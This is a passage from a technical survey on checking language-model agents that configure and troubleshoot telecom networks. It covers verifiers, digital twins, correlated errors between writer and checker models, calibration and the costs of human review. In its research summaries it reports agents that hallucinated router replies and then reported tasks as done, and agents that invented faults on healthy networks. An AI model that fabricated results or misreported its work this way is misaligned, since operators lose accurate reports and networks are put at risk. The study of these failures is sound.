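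One useful check compares the network before and after the change and lists every kind of traffic that the routers would treat differently. The alerts would be on that list, but an engineer would have to recognise that they matter. A new rule can also conflict with old ones in several places at once. Ding and colleagues argue that ordinary verifiers are poorly suited to finding these conflicts because they can stop at the first violation for each flow, and fixing that violation may create others. Staff at one university told the researchers that they deploy new rules first and fix conflicts when users complain.

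### Digital twins and emulated networks

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a network on which an operator can try a change before applying it. For routers, the copy can be an emulation that runs the vendors' own software, so it reproduces quirks that a verifier's model lacks. In *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025), software builds a copy of the network in containers (isolated programs on a server), applies the language model's configuration, and tests whether neighbouring routers connect and selected endpoints can reach each other. The language model receives a pass or fail result with a report, and tries again if the configuration failed.

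For the server, an engineer could send TCP and UDP packets from a copy of 10.0.5.20 and see which ones leave. The UDP packets are needed to expose the `deny tcp` error. The test would miss the unprotected router C unless somebody also switched off B's link. An emulation catches errors in how the routers behave, but a verifier is better at covering cases nobody thought to test.

Optical networks need a different kind of twin, one that calculates how light behaves in the fibre, because a change in power on one stretch can weaken signals on several stretches beyond it. *Large language models for optical network O&M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that add channels, balance power and diagnose faults. The design simulates each configuration change in a twin before applying it and requires human approval for high-risk operations.

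In one demonstration, an operator asked for four new channels between two nodes of a five-node network. The model called a routing tool, chose a path by delay, link stability and free channels, and then called a second tool to confirm that all four signals would be strong enough. The other demonstrations, which identified uneven power and a simulated fibre break, were equally small. Li and colleagues show that the steps can work together, but they report no error rates, so it is unclear how often the twin would catch a bad proposal.

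Today's digital twins model networks imperfectly. Engineers often lack accurate measurements of the fibre and amplifiers, and most optical networks collect data only about every 15 minutes. Most twins also leave out capacity, delay and the service levels promised to customers. A twin that uses the same outdated measurement as the agent will repeat the agent's mistake and show spare capacity on a link that has since filled up.

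### Staged rollout, monitoring and rollback

Some errors appear only under real traffic. In a staged rollout, the operator applies a change to a few devices, watches them for a while and then continues with the rest. Optical engineers similarly add channels in batches at quiet times and adjust the power gradually, according to Li and colleagues.

A staged rollout limits the number of customers affected, N in the estimate of expected harm. Suppose a rule has to go on 50 routers, each serving 2,000 customers, and a mistake in it cuts off all of a router's customers for the half-hour it takes to notice. Applying the rule everywhere at once would cause 50,000 customer-hours of lost service, while applying it to two routers first would cause 2,000. This works only if the damage stays on the trial devices. It spread at Rogers, where the distribution routers flooded the core with routes, and at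 AT&T, where other equipment passed on the error from a single new element. A trial can also end too early. For example, an afternoon trial would not reveal that a rule breaks the nightly backup.

The last defence is to monitor the network after the change and roll back if something goes wrong. Using a confirmed commit, the agent could apply the server rule with a ten-minute timer and confirm it only if a set of tests passes.

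The choice of tests matters as much here as in the emulation. An alarm for lost service would not detect the error in `deny tcp`, because a block that lets too much through doesn't interrupt anything. Someone has to test directly that the server can no longer send UDP. Automatic rollback also can't repair damage that continues after the old settings return. It can't recover data that the attacker copied while the faulty rule was in place, and AT&T's rollback did not reconnect its customers.

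### When a model checks a model

A second language model is an appealing substitute for these checks because it can read any configuration and doesn't need a hand-built model of every protocol. *RAG-driven Multi-Agent LLM Framework with Task Decomposition for Beyond 5G Auto-Configuration* (Sarıdaş, Salan and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the better results. Its system writes settings for a 5G base station in separate blocks. A checking agent examines each block for missing parameters, impossible values and conflicts, and sends only the faulty blocks back for rewriting. A person approves the final commands.

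The team used each method to generate 100 configurations for each of ten requests, then ran them in an emulator. A configuration succeeded if it matched the request and the base station started without errors. Writing and checking the configuration block by block succeeded 94.4% of the time and took 80 seconds on average, compared with 46 seconds for writing and checking the whole file at once. Checking helped most on the hardest request, where it raised the success rate from 39% to 89% for configurations written in one pass and from 47% to 88% for those written in blocks.

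GPT-OSS-120B was both the writer and the checker. Over 99% of the errors that remained after block-by-block checking were invalid values, so the checker removed almost all the syntax errors and duplicates but still accepted some impossible settings. One likely reason is that a model that writes a wrong value will often accept it when checking. The emulator exposed these failures, but the team used it only to score the results. An operator could use it to test changes that pass the checker before applying them to the live network.

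Using a different model as the checker helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same true and false statements. They call it false agreement when two models both accept a false statement, and calculate its rate as

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and only the first term remains.

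If one model writes changes, another checks them, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independent errors would make both wrong in 1% of cases, so the checker would catch 90% of the writer's errors. In one set of measurements, which read each model's judgement from its internal activity, the average correlation between two models of the same family was 0.36. At that correlation, both would be wrong in 4.2% of cases, and the checker would catch only 58% of the errors. For models from different families, the correlation was 0.26, which gives a catch rate of 67%. Keeping the family the same but halving the checker's error rate would give 71%, so a more accurate checker can be a better choice than one from a different family.

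In the measured results, pairing models from different families helped little or not at all. With that method, pairs from different families both accepted 8.9% of the false statements, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another method, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. In the hardest comparison, up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more of their errors than weak ones, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. These experiments used general statements and questions, and nobody seems to have measured the same correlations for router configurations.

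Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model about two opposite statements, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. An operator could ask a checker whether the server can reach the internet and, separately, whether it is cut off from it. But a model that answers both questions wrongly still passes this test.

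A verifier's errors have different causes from a language model's. The verifier may represent a protocol incorrectly, but it won't treat a rule as TCP just because the last ten were. The two are therefore less likely to make the same mistake about how a configuration behaves. They can still share a mistake about what the configuration is for if the language model supplies the requirements that the verifier checks.

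### Do verified proposals answer the hallucination objection?

Gajjar and Shah want language models to coordinate radio networks, but they would treat the model's outputs as proposals instead of commands. Before a proposal reached the live network, software would check it against formal constraints and the mobile standards, and a digital twin would measure its effect on performance. This is their response to critics who consider rule-based software inherently safer because a hallucinated routing policy or a misdiagnosed fault could cause a national outage. Gajjar and Shah think this design would keep the model's flexibility without giving up the reliability that full autonomy requires.

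They did not test this design, but much of the evidence above supports the idea behind it. A verifier can catch a rule that leaves UDP open or a path unprotected, whether a person or a model wrote it and regardless of how the error arose. The reply is a good one for properties that can be stated exactly, such as reachability, isolation and link capacity, if the verifier supports the network's features and models them correctly.

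The argument fails if the model misreads the request. Suppose an engineer writes "cut off the compromised server", meaning 10.0.5.20, but the model takes the address 10.0.5.21 from an old ticket about a different server. The model writes a rule to block 10.0.5.21 and a formal requirement that no packet from that address may reach the internet. The verifier proves that the rule meets the requirement, and a test on the twin gives the same result. After the change, the monitor shows that 10.0.5.21 has stopped sending traffic. Every check has passed, but the attacker is still sending data from 10.0.5.20.

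Language models misread requests often enough to matter. Xumi gives its model an up-to-date table of the network's names and addresses, but with GPT-4o it still interpreted only 98.5% of requests correctly on a campus network and 90% on a cloud network before staff gave it any feedback. Masood and Nofal's translation check also left 5.6% of answers wrong, because a rule can use all the right names and still mean something else.

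Sometimes a request has more than one reasonable meaning. Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*, give the example of a new rule that accepts routes with a certain tag. An existing rule rejects routes that have passed through a certain network, and some routes match both. The router accepts those routes if the new rule goes at the top of the list and rejects them if it goes at the bottom. The rule is correct either way, so even a model that never hallucinated would have to guess which result the engineer wanted.

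Access lists in real networks often contain overlapping rules with opposite actions. Mondal and colleagues examined 237 access lists at a large cloud company and found that 69 had at least one such pair and 48 had more than 20. On a university campus, 37.7% of 11,088 lists had such pairs, or about 18.6% excluding cases in which one rule is just an exception to a broader one.

The Clarify prototype splits the work between the model, Batfish and the engineer. The model writes one new rule and a short formal specification, which the engineer compares with the original request. Batfish then checks that the rule matches the specification. To decide where the rule belongs, Clarify shows the engineer an example whose result depends on which of two positions the rule takes, and the engineer picks the right result. Each answer rules out half of the remaining positions, so placing a rule that overlaps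 with 100 others would take about seven questions. However, the prototype can place rules only at the top or bottom. In a small test with 14 routing policies, GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly, but the engineer still had to answer 17 questions.

Software can detect some missing information in a request. *Bridging Language Models and Formal Methods for Intent-Driven Optical Network Design* (Bekri, Abane and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model must restate each request in a strict grammar. If the user asked for a "fair" budget, the grammar rejects the word because it requires a dollar amount, and the system asks the user for one. The check fails if the model fills in the missing information itself. For example, if it invents a budget of $50,000, the grammar accepts the figure, and the planning software then designs a network to fit it.

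Gajjar and Shah's reply is strongest for rules that apply to every change, whatever the engineer meant by a request. An operator can require that emergency calls always have a working path and that engineers can always reach the routers. A verifier can enforce both rules even if the model has misunderstood its task. But the verifier would still pass a change that blocks the wrong server, so someone who knows what the request meant has to check the model's interpretation. In Clarify, that means reading a few lines of specification and answering questions about examples, which is much less work than checking the whole configuration.

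## Can the model tell when it should ask a person?

Checking the model's reading of every request is still a lot of work, even when each check is short. If the model could flag the requests it had probably misread and the diagnoses it had probably got wrong, the operator could send only those to a person. That would save most of the review work, provided the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

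### Calibration and selective prediction

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the diagnoses to which it gives 90% confidence, 90% should be correct, and the same should hold at every other level:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

In selective prediction, the operator sets a threshold for that confidence. The system acts alone at or above the threshold and asks a person below it. Consider again an agent that drafts 1,000 changes, 50 of them wrong, and suppose it is perfectly calibrated. It assigns 99% confidence to 600 changes (6 wrong), 95% to 200 (10 wrong), 90% to 140 (14 wrong) and 67% to the last 60 (20 wrong).

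| Threshold | Handled alone | Wrong among these | Error rate | Wrong changes escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 90% | 940 | 30 | 3.2% | 20 |
| 95% | 800 | 16 | 2.0% | 34 |
| 99% | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 44 |

With the threshold at 95%, a person reviews a fifth of the changes, including 34 of the 50 wrong ones. A random fifth would include about ten. About one in six of the reviewed changes is wrong, compared with one in twenty overall. This should make the errors easier to catch, since people miss rare errors more often.

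Reviewers can still miss errors in the changes the model escalates. If they caught errors at the same rate as Hossain's volunteers with the log, they would approve about 11 of the 34 wrong changes they reviewed. Together with the 16 that nobody reviewed, about 27 wrong changes would reach the network, compared with 16 if people had reviewed all 1,000 changes. The best threshold depends on how much work a review takes and how much damage an error does.

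For escalation, it matters most that the agent gives wrong proposals lower confidence than right ones. Calibration does not guarantee this. Because 95% of these changes are right, an agent that gave every one 95% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for choosing which to escalate. An agent that always stated a figure 20 points too low would be badly calibrated but still useful, because the operator could lower the threshold to match.

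### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest signal to get is a confidence score that the model writes beside its answer, like the one on the approval screen that Cui and colleagues describe. But the model generates the score too, so whatever misled it about the fault can also distort the score. In the NetConfArena runs where an agent hallucinated replies from the routers and then reported the task as done, the agent would probably have given a high score.

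A second source is the probability the model assigns to its own words as it produces them. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that these probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions after the first stage of training, but much less so after the later stages that turned the model into an assistant. The probabilities also measure confidence in a particular wording, so a model that is certain about a fault may split its probability between "failing transceiver" and "bad optical module", which mean the same thing.

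Some researchers have tried to base the score on evidence instead. In 2023, a Microsoft team proposed PACE-LM, a method for cloud incidents in which GPT-4 first judges whether similar past incidents provide enough evidence to assess a cause, then scores the proposed cause. This order makes sense for networks, because even a plausible diagnosis is doubtful when there is little evidence to judge it by.

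### Asking the same question several times

A model that is guessing tends to give different answers when asked the same question again. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The disagreement shows that the model was guessing, though any one of the answers could have passed for a fact.

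Names and dates are easy to compare. Diagnoses come in different words each time, so a program has to group them by meaning before it counts them. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford described in *Nature* in 2024, does this in three steps. The system samples several answers to the same question. A language model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Finally, the system calculates how spread out the answers are:

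H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose ten diagnoses of the failing link between two cities use ten different wordings. Eight blame the optical component, one blames congestion and one blames a wrong packet size. Then H is 0.92 bits. If the split were four, three and three, H would be 1.57 bits, and if all ten blamed the same component it would be zero. Without the grouping, ten different wordings would always give 3.32 bits, and the measure would reveal nothing.

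A network verifier could group sampled configurations, since it can compute whether two that are written differently would forward traffic in the same way. The method needs one model run per sample, which is practical for a diagnosis that only reads data. An agent can't sample ten repairs on a live network, because the first repair changes the network.

A model can make the same mistake every time, so agreement among its answers is weaker evidence than disagreement. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it replied two or three. The right answer is one, so no vote among the ten replies could have produced it. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect arbitrary errors, not those a model makes consistently. The access rules that models wrongly limited to TCP after a series of requests about TCP are probably a similar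 case. If the earlier requests caused the error, they would cause it in most of the samples.

### A guarantee that assumes a stable network

Conformal prediction turns any confidence score, even a badly calibrated one, into a list of answers with a known chance of including the right answer. If an operator wants the list to include the true cause of a fault at least 90% of the time, the permitted miss rate, α, is 0.1.

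1. The operator collects n past faults with known causes and has the model assign a confidence to each possible cause.
2. Each past fault gets a score of one minus the confidence that the model gave to the true cause. A high score means that the true cause surprised the model.
3. The operator sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 past faults, this is the 90th.
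4. For a new fault, the list includes every cause whose score is no higher than that.

If the 90th score is 0.85, the list includes every cause with a confidence of at least 15%. If the model assigns a new fault 70% for the optical component, 20% for congestion and 10% for packet size, the list contains the first two, so the system escalates the fault. If the optical component had 92%, it would be the only cause on the list and the agent could go ahead.

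The guarantee is an average over all faults, including the escalated ones. Suppose 600 of 1,000 faults get a list with a single cause, and the agent handles those alone. The method may miss the true cause in 100 of the 1,000, and all 100 could be among the 600. The agent would then be wrong in 17% of the cases it handled alone, even though the 90% guarantee held. The method also needs a fixed set of possible answers, so it suits diagnosis from a catalogue of known faults much better than writing a configuration.

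It also assumes that the past faults and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they could equally well have arrived in any order. New router software, a new type of equipment or a shift in traffic breaks this assumption by producing faults that the past cases don't represent. An update to the model also breaks it. The guarantee is therefore weakest just after a change, which is when outages like AT&T's begin.

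An operator can recalibrate using recent faults, but only if someone finds out their true causes. If nobody checks the cases that the agent handles alone, its unnoticed errors are counted as successes, and the threshold gradually shifts to let the agent handle more cases alone. Having engineers check a random sample of those cases would prevent this with a modest amount of work.

### Why models guess

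All of these signals would work better if models declined to answer when they had little to go on. Kalai and colleagues trace the habit of guessing to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns the patterns in a large body of text, but some facts follow no pattern. An earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), argues that a model that predicts text well will make some facts up even under ideal conditions. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should invent at least 20% of birthdays when asked. Much of what an agent needs to know about a network is equally arbitrary, such as which address belongs to which customer, and most of it is not in the training text.

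The later stages of training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined graded this way. The tenth gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty, though possibly less than for a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

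They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. Answering with 80% confidence loses a point on average, while answering with 95% confidence gains half a point. An operator could use the same scheme to test an agent, by setting several targets in turn and checking whether its error rate falls as the target rises. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would pass.

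The same argument applies to the network tests. A pass rate like NetConfArena's counts both a wrong submission and an unfinished task as failures, so training an agent to raise that rate would teach it to submit something before its turns ran out. Letting the model search documents does not change the incentive, because when the search finds nothing, a guess still scores better than an admission that it doesn't know.

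### How often current models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this habit for the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. It asked 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and a revision in October 2026 removed questions that had become too easy. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

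wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it can't give the right answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

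A rate of 59% does not mean that most of a model's answers are wrong, because right answers are not in the formula. The firm also publishes each model's share of right answers or its net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones. From these figures, one can work out roughly what each model did with 100 questions:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
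|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79 | 12 | 9 | 13% |

The two Gemini models show the trade-off of selective prediction. Argon is seldom wrong but leaves about half of the questions unanswered, while Carbon answers more of them and is wrong somewhat more often. Fable guesses more readily than Opus when it lacks the right answer, yet a smaller share of its answers are wrong because it has the right answer more often. The last column is more useful than the hallucination rate for an operator deciding what an agent may do alone.

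The rate can change quickly from one version to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate on the older test fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the revised test, it rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. An operator that sets a threshold for one version should therefore measure the rate again before installing the next.

These questions test factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They don't involve network actions, and an agent on a network can look things up. A model that declines to answer a legal question may still commit a doubtful routing change. Guessing is also sometimes useful. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, it noted that an attempt that might fail can be useful in work such as coding, whereas a made-up fact helps nobody. A guess can be similarly useful in a network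 emulator, where a failure does little harm.

### When nothing is wrong with the network

*FaulT-Bench* (2026) comes closer to an operator's problem by testing whether an agent questions a false report. Its 200 tickets cover eight small emulated networks. Eighty tickets describe a real fault accurately, and 48 describe a real fault but name the wrong device or cause. In the other 72 cases, the network is healthy. One of these tickets reports that a site's gateway "drops out for a few seconds at random" and names a router as the suspected cause. The gateway actually answers every test packet, so the right response is that there is no fault.

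The researchers ran each of three agents three times on every ticket. Claude Code used the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. SADE used the same model with added troubleshooting playbooks. ReAct, a simpler loop of reasoning and tool calls, used GPT-5.

The agents were good at rejecting a false explanation when the network had a real fault. On a scale from zero to one, they averaged 0.93 with accurate tickets, 0.96 when the ticket blamed the wrong device and 0.91 when it gave the wrong cause. They did worse on healthy networks, where SADE reported a fault in 24% of the runs it finished, ReAct in 16% and Claude Code in 11%. In their logs, the agents correctly disproved the reported symptom but then kept looking until they found a harmless condition to present as the cause.

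SADE's playbooks seem to have given it more things to blame. The language model that graded the runs also scored SADE's reasoning on these healthy networks the highest of the three agents, at 0.93 out of 1. A reviewer or checking model that judges a diagnosis by how well the agent argues for it would therefore have trusted SADE, which raised the most false alarms.

The researchers then rewrote the 72 false tickets in different styles. The table gives the share of finished runs in which each agent reported a nonexistent fault, and the share of Claude Code's runs that reached the turn limit without an answer.

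| Style of the false ticket | SADE | ReAct | Claude Code | Claude Code: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 24% | 16% | 11% | 8% |
| Non-technical, certain of the cause | 20% | 20% | 7% | 17% |
| Non-technical, hesitant, names no cause | 32% | 39% | 20% | 21% |
| Non-technical, unsure of the cause | 28% | 32% | 51% | 43% |
| The same, without addresses or device names | 34% | 45% | 74% | 49% |

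The agents handled tickets from confident but mistaken users about as well as the technical ones, because they can test a definite claim. With the vaguest tickets, Claude Code gave no answer in about half of its runs, raised a false alarm in most of the rest, and correctly found nothing wrong in only about 13%. On average, its runs without an answer cost more than twice as much as those it finished.

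Repeating the runs would probably have exposed only some of these errors. The score varied by half a point or more across the three runs in about 48 (8%) of the 600 combinations of agent and original ticket. The agents raised 105 false alarms on the original tickets, which suggests that some false alarms recurred in every run.

The researchers wrote the tickets themselves, and both models are well behind the newest ones, so the percentages may not hold at a real help desk. The pattern still suggests a simple rule for escalation that doesn't rely on the model's confidence. Software can count the addresses and device names in a ticket and, if there are none, ask the user for details before an agent starts work.

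### Errors that confidence cannot flag

Confidence is a useful signal when the model's information fits several answers. If packet loss could come from a failing component or from congestion, repeated diagnoses will tend to differ, and conformal prediction will tend to return both causes. The same signals have a fair chance of exposing an invented name or command.

Checks that compare repeated answers fail when everything the model can see supports the same wrong answer. Ten more runs of the agent that wanted to move traffic off the failing link would have read the same hour-old measurement and drafted the same change, giving a semantic entropy of zero. A model can also misread a request the same way every time. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. They leave such errors out of their theory because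 the mistake can't be detected from the question and answer alone.

A partial repair escapes review for a different reason. An agent that has found two of three faults can be rightly confident about both, because its confidence applies only to the faults it has found. Confidence in a change also does not reflect how much damage the change could do. An agent may be 99% sure of a setting on a laboratory router and 99% sure of one on a core router that serves a whole country, and a 95% threshold would allow it to make both changes without asking a person.

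An operator can cover some of these gaps with rules that ignore the model's confidence and send a change to a person based on facts that software can read directly, such as the number of devices affected or the age of the data behind the change. A rule requiring human review of any reroute based on a measurement more than five minutes old would have stopped the agent's change to the failing link.

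## When is human review worth its cost and delay?

A five-minute limit on the age of measurements would also send many sound reroutes to a person. Each review takes an engineer's time, and the faulty link keeps losing packets until the engineer decides. To judge whether review is worthwhile, an operator has to compare the harm an average review prevents with the engineer's time it takes and the packets lost during the delay.

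### The value of one review

When an agent proposes a change, the operator can apply it at once or have an engineer review it first. Comparing these options requires eight quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance that the proposal is wrong |
| d | Catch rate of the engineer (earlier formulas called this c) |
| L | Loss if a wrong proposal runs |
| F | Cost of handling a wrong proposal that the engineer caught, such as drafting a new one |
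| c | Labour for one review |
| w | Cost of waiting for the review |
| f | Chance that the engineer refuses a right proposal |
| R | Cost of one such mistaken refusal |

Without review, the expected cost is pL. With review, the operator always pays c + w. A wrong proposal then costs L if the engineer misses it and F if the engineer catches it, while a right proposal costs R if the engineer refuses it. The expected total is

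c + w + p(1 − d)L + pdF + (1 − p)fR

Review pays when this is less than pL, which simplifies to

p·d·(L − F) > c + w + (1 − p)·f·R

The left side is the average saving from a review, and the right side is its average cost.

The cases below are invented. They assume that F and f are zero and that an engineer catches 70% of wrong proposals, spends five minutes on each review and costs €60 an hour. Cutting off 50,000 customers for two hours, at €2 per customer per hour, would cause a loss of €200,000.

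| Proposed change | p | L | Average saving | Labour | Waiting | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned change to a core router | 5% | €200,000 | €7,000 | €5 | €0 | Yes |
| The same, after an automatic check that removes nine errors in ten | 0.5% | €200,000 | €700 | €5 | €0 | Yes |
| Restart of a process at a small base station | 2% | €200 | €2.80 | €5 | €0 | No |
| Core-router repair during an outage | 5% | €200,000 | €7,000 | €5 | €10,000 | No |

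In the first row, review is worth its cost almost regardless of how good the reviewer is. Even at a catch rate of 14%, which testers achieved when Anthropic showed them dangerous commands, review would save €1,400 for €5 of labour.

In the last row, the outage costs €1,000 a minute and approval takes ten minutes, so review would be worth its cost only if the engineer could decide within about seven. An engineer who is already looking at the right graphs might manage that, but not one who is asleep at home. The loss L may be smaller in an outage, because customers who have no service can't lose it again. But it may be larger if the wrong repair spreads the fault or locks the engineers out of the routers.

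An automatic check affects the case for human review most when time is short. With the check in place, reviewing the planned change still saves €700 on average, far more than the labour costs. In the outage, the same check cuts the longest worthwhile wait for review from seven minutes to about 42 seconds. Rollback has a similar effect because it reduces the loss, L. If a confirmed commit would limit that loss to €20,000, the average saving from review is again €700.

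The terms set to zero matter most for small changes. If reviewers refuse 12.5% of correct proposals, as Hossain's volunteers did with the log, and each refusal takes half an hour to recheck, mistaken refusals add about €3.70 to the average cost of a review. That is trivial beside a saving of €7,000 but more than the whole saving on the base-station restart. Mistaken refusals can also matter in an outage. If each one prolongs the outage by half an hour, they add an average of about €3,600 per review, half of what the review saves.

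### All or nothing

A simpler version of this rule assumes that the reviewer catches every error and that F, f and w are zero. Review is then worthwhile when p is greater than c/L. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls this the standard cost-loss model and traces it to a 1977 paper by Murphy. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives an equivalent rule that allows for errors that remain after review.

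The quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming applied the same comparison to factory goods in 1986. His criterion gives a tipping point between inspecting nothing and inspecting everything (Baudin, 2017). Likewise, if a set of changes all have the same p and L and one is worth reviewing, they all are. Reviewing a random half makes sense only as a way to measure p.

A mixture can be best when errors build on one another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a conceptual model, with no data behind it, in which the average cost per action is

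T(a) = r(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa)

where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, r is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly unreviewed errors add to one another. Suppose r is €5, h is €1.50 and β is 1.5. The cheapest policy is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed, for an average cost of €3.64. Reviewing nothing costs €3.75 and reviewing everything costs €5, so in this case the ideal mixture hardly beats full autonomy. Choosing the riskiest 22% for review, rather than a random 22%, would save more.

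### Finding the numbers

No operator seems to have published p, d and L for its agents. British financial firms offer a rough comparison, based on changes made by people and conventional software. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, analysed more than a million changes to live systems in 2019. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that 1.6% of all the changes caused an incident, as did 3.8% of major changes and 1.5% of emergency ones. Customers were affected by 14% of the incidents, or about one change in 450.

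These rates describe changes that had already passed the firms' checks, so they correspond to p(1 − d), not p. They also cover banks and similar firms, not networks. Failed changes were rare, but they caused 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents and 24% of the high-severity ones, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*.

Firms sent major changes for approval to committees called change advisory boards, which approved more than 90% of them. Out of 1,000 proposals, the boards would have refused at most 100. If 3.8% of the other 900 went wrong, the boards would have let through about 34 bad changes. Even if every change they refused was bad, they would have stopped at most three-quarters of the bad changes, and probably far fewer. The FCA suggested that boards might be coordinating changes more than checking them.

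Formal approval can add risk. *Streamlining change approval*, from the software delivery research programme DORA, reports that approval by outside boards or senior managers slowed delivery, with no evidence of fewer failed changes. Slow approval led teams to release larger batches less often, and larger batches were associated with more failures. A long wait gives engineers a reason to bundle twenty changes into one request, which raises L in the rule and probably lowers d. DORA recommends review by a colleague who knows the work, automatic tests, and extra scrutiny only for high-risk changes.

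L, the average loss from a wrong change, is the hardest number to estimate because a few disasters can dominate it. Suppose 99 out of 100 wrong changes cost €2,000 each and the other costs €20 million. The average loss is then about €202,000. But an operator that examined 50 past wrong changes would have a 61% chance of finding no disaster. In that case it would estimate L at €2,000, about a hundredth of the true figure.

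A good record is also weak evidence that review is unnecessary. For the planned core-router change, a €5 review is worth its cost unless the error probability p is below about one in 28,000. Lonkar points out that the risk is still above zero even when no errors have been observed. With no errors in n changes, the upper end of a 95% confidence range for p is about 3/n, so an operator would need about 84,000 flawless changes to show that p was low enough. At ten core-router changes a day, that would take 23 years, and the agent, the routers and the kind of change would all have to stay the same. For the small restart, review is no longer worth its cost once p falls below 3.6%, and an operator could show that with about 84 flawless restarts.

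Operators can measure d and f by recording what happens to each proposal. Lonkar suggests separating errors the reviewer corrected, errors the reviewer accepted, correct outputs the reviewer changed needlessly, and cases that needed another opinion. Accepted errors are the hardest to count, because they appear in the record only if someone finds them later.

### More hallucination can make review less useful

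Wang and colleagues treat hallucination as a reason for human review. In the rule, hallucination raises p, which favours review, but it also lowers d, because fluent, plausible errors are harder to spot. The saving from review depends on the product of p and d.

In a hypothetical case, two models propose changes that could each cost €200,000. The first is wrong 2% of the time, mostly in obvious ways, and reviewers catch 90% of its errors. The second is wrong 3% of the time, but its errors look like competent work and reviewers catch only 40% of them.

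| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| p × d | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Average saving from review | €3,600 | €2,400 |
| Expected loss that remains after review | €400 | €3,600 |

The second model is more dangerous, yet review of its work is worth a third less. The value of review can fall like this only if the errors become harder to recognise or the reviewer becomes less careful. If a model made all the first model's errors plus some hallucinations, and reviewers stayed equally alert, review would save at least as much even though the average catch rate would fall.

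The rule compares only two options, reviewing the agent's proposals and applying them unreviewed. In the last row of the table, reviewing the second model's proposals saves far more than it costs in labour, but the operator would still lose €3,600 per change on average. The operator might do better to have an engineer make these changes without the agent, or to add an automatic check that finds what reviewers miss.

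An automatic check can also lower d, because it leaves fewer errors for reviewers to find, and people miss errors more often when they are rare. In the second row of the earlier table, if d fell from 70% to 40%, the saving would fall from €700 to €400.

### When there are too few reviewers

The rule applies to one review at a time, but reviewers' time is limited. At five minutes each, reviewing 2,000 changes a day takes 10,000 minutes, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. The British financial firms made far fewer changes, an average of 35,000 per firm in 2019, or 96 a day, according to King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*. Reviewing that many would take one person a full shift.

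Staff who can just keep up on average will still fall behind when proposals arrive unevenly. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait before a review starts:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v²)/2 × m

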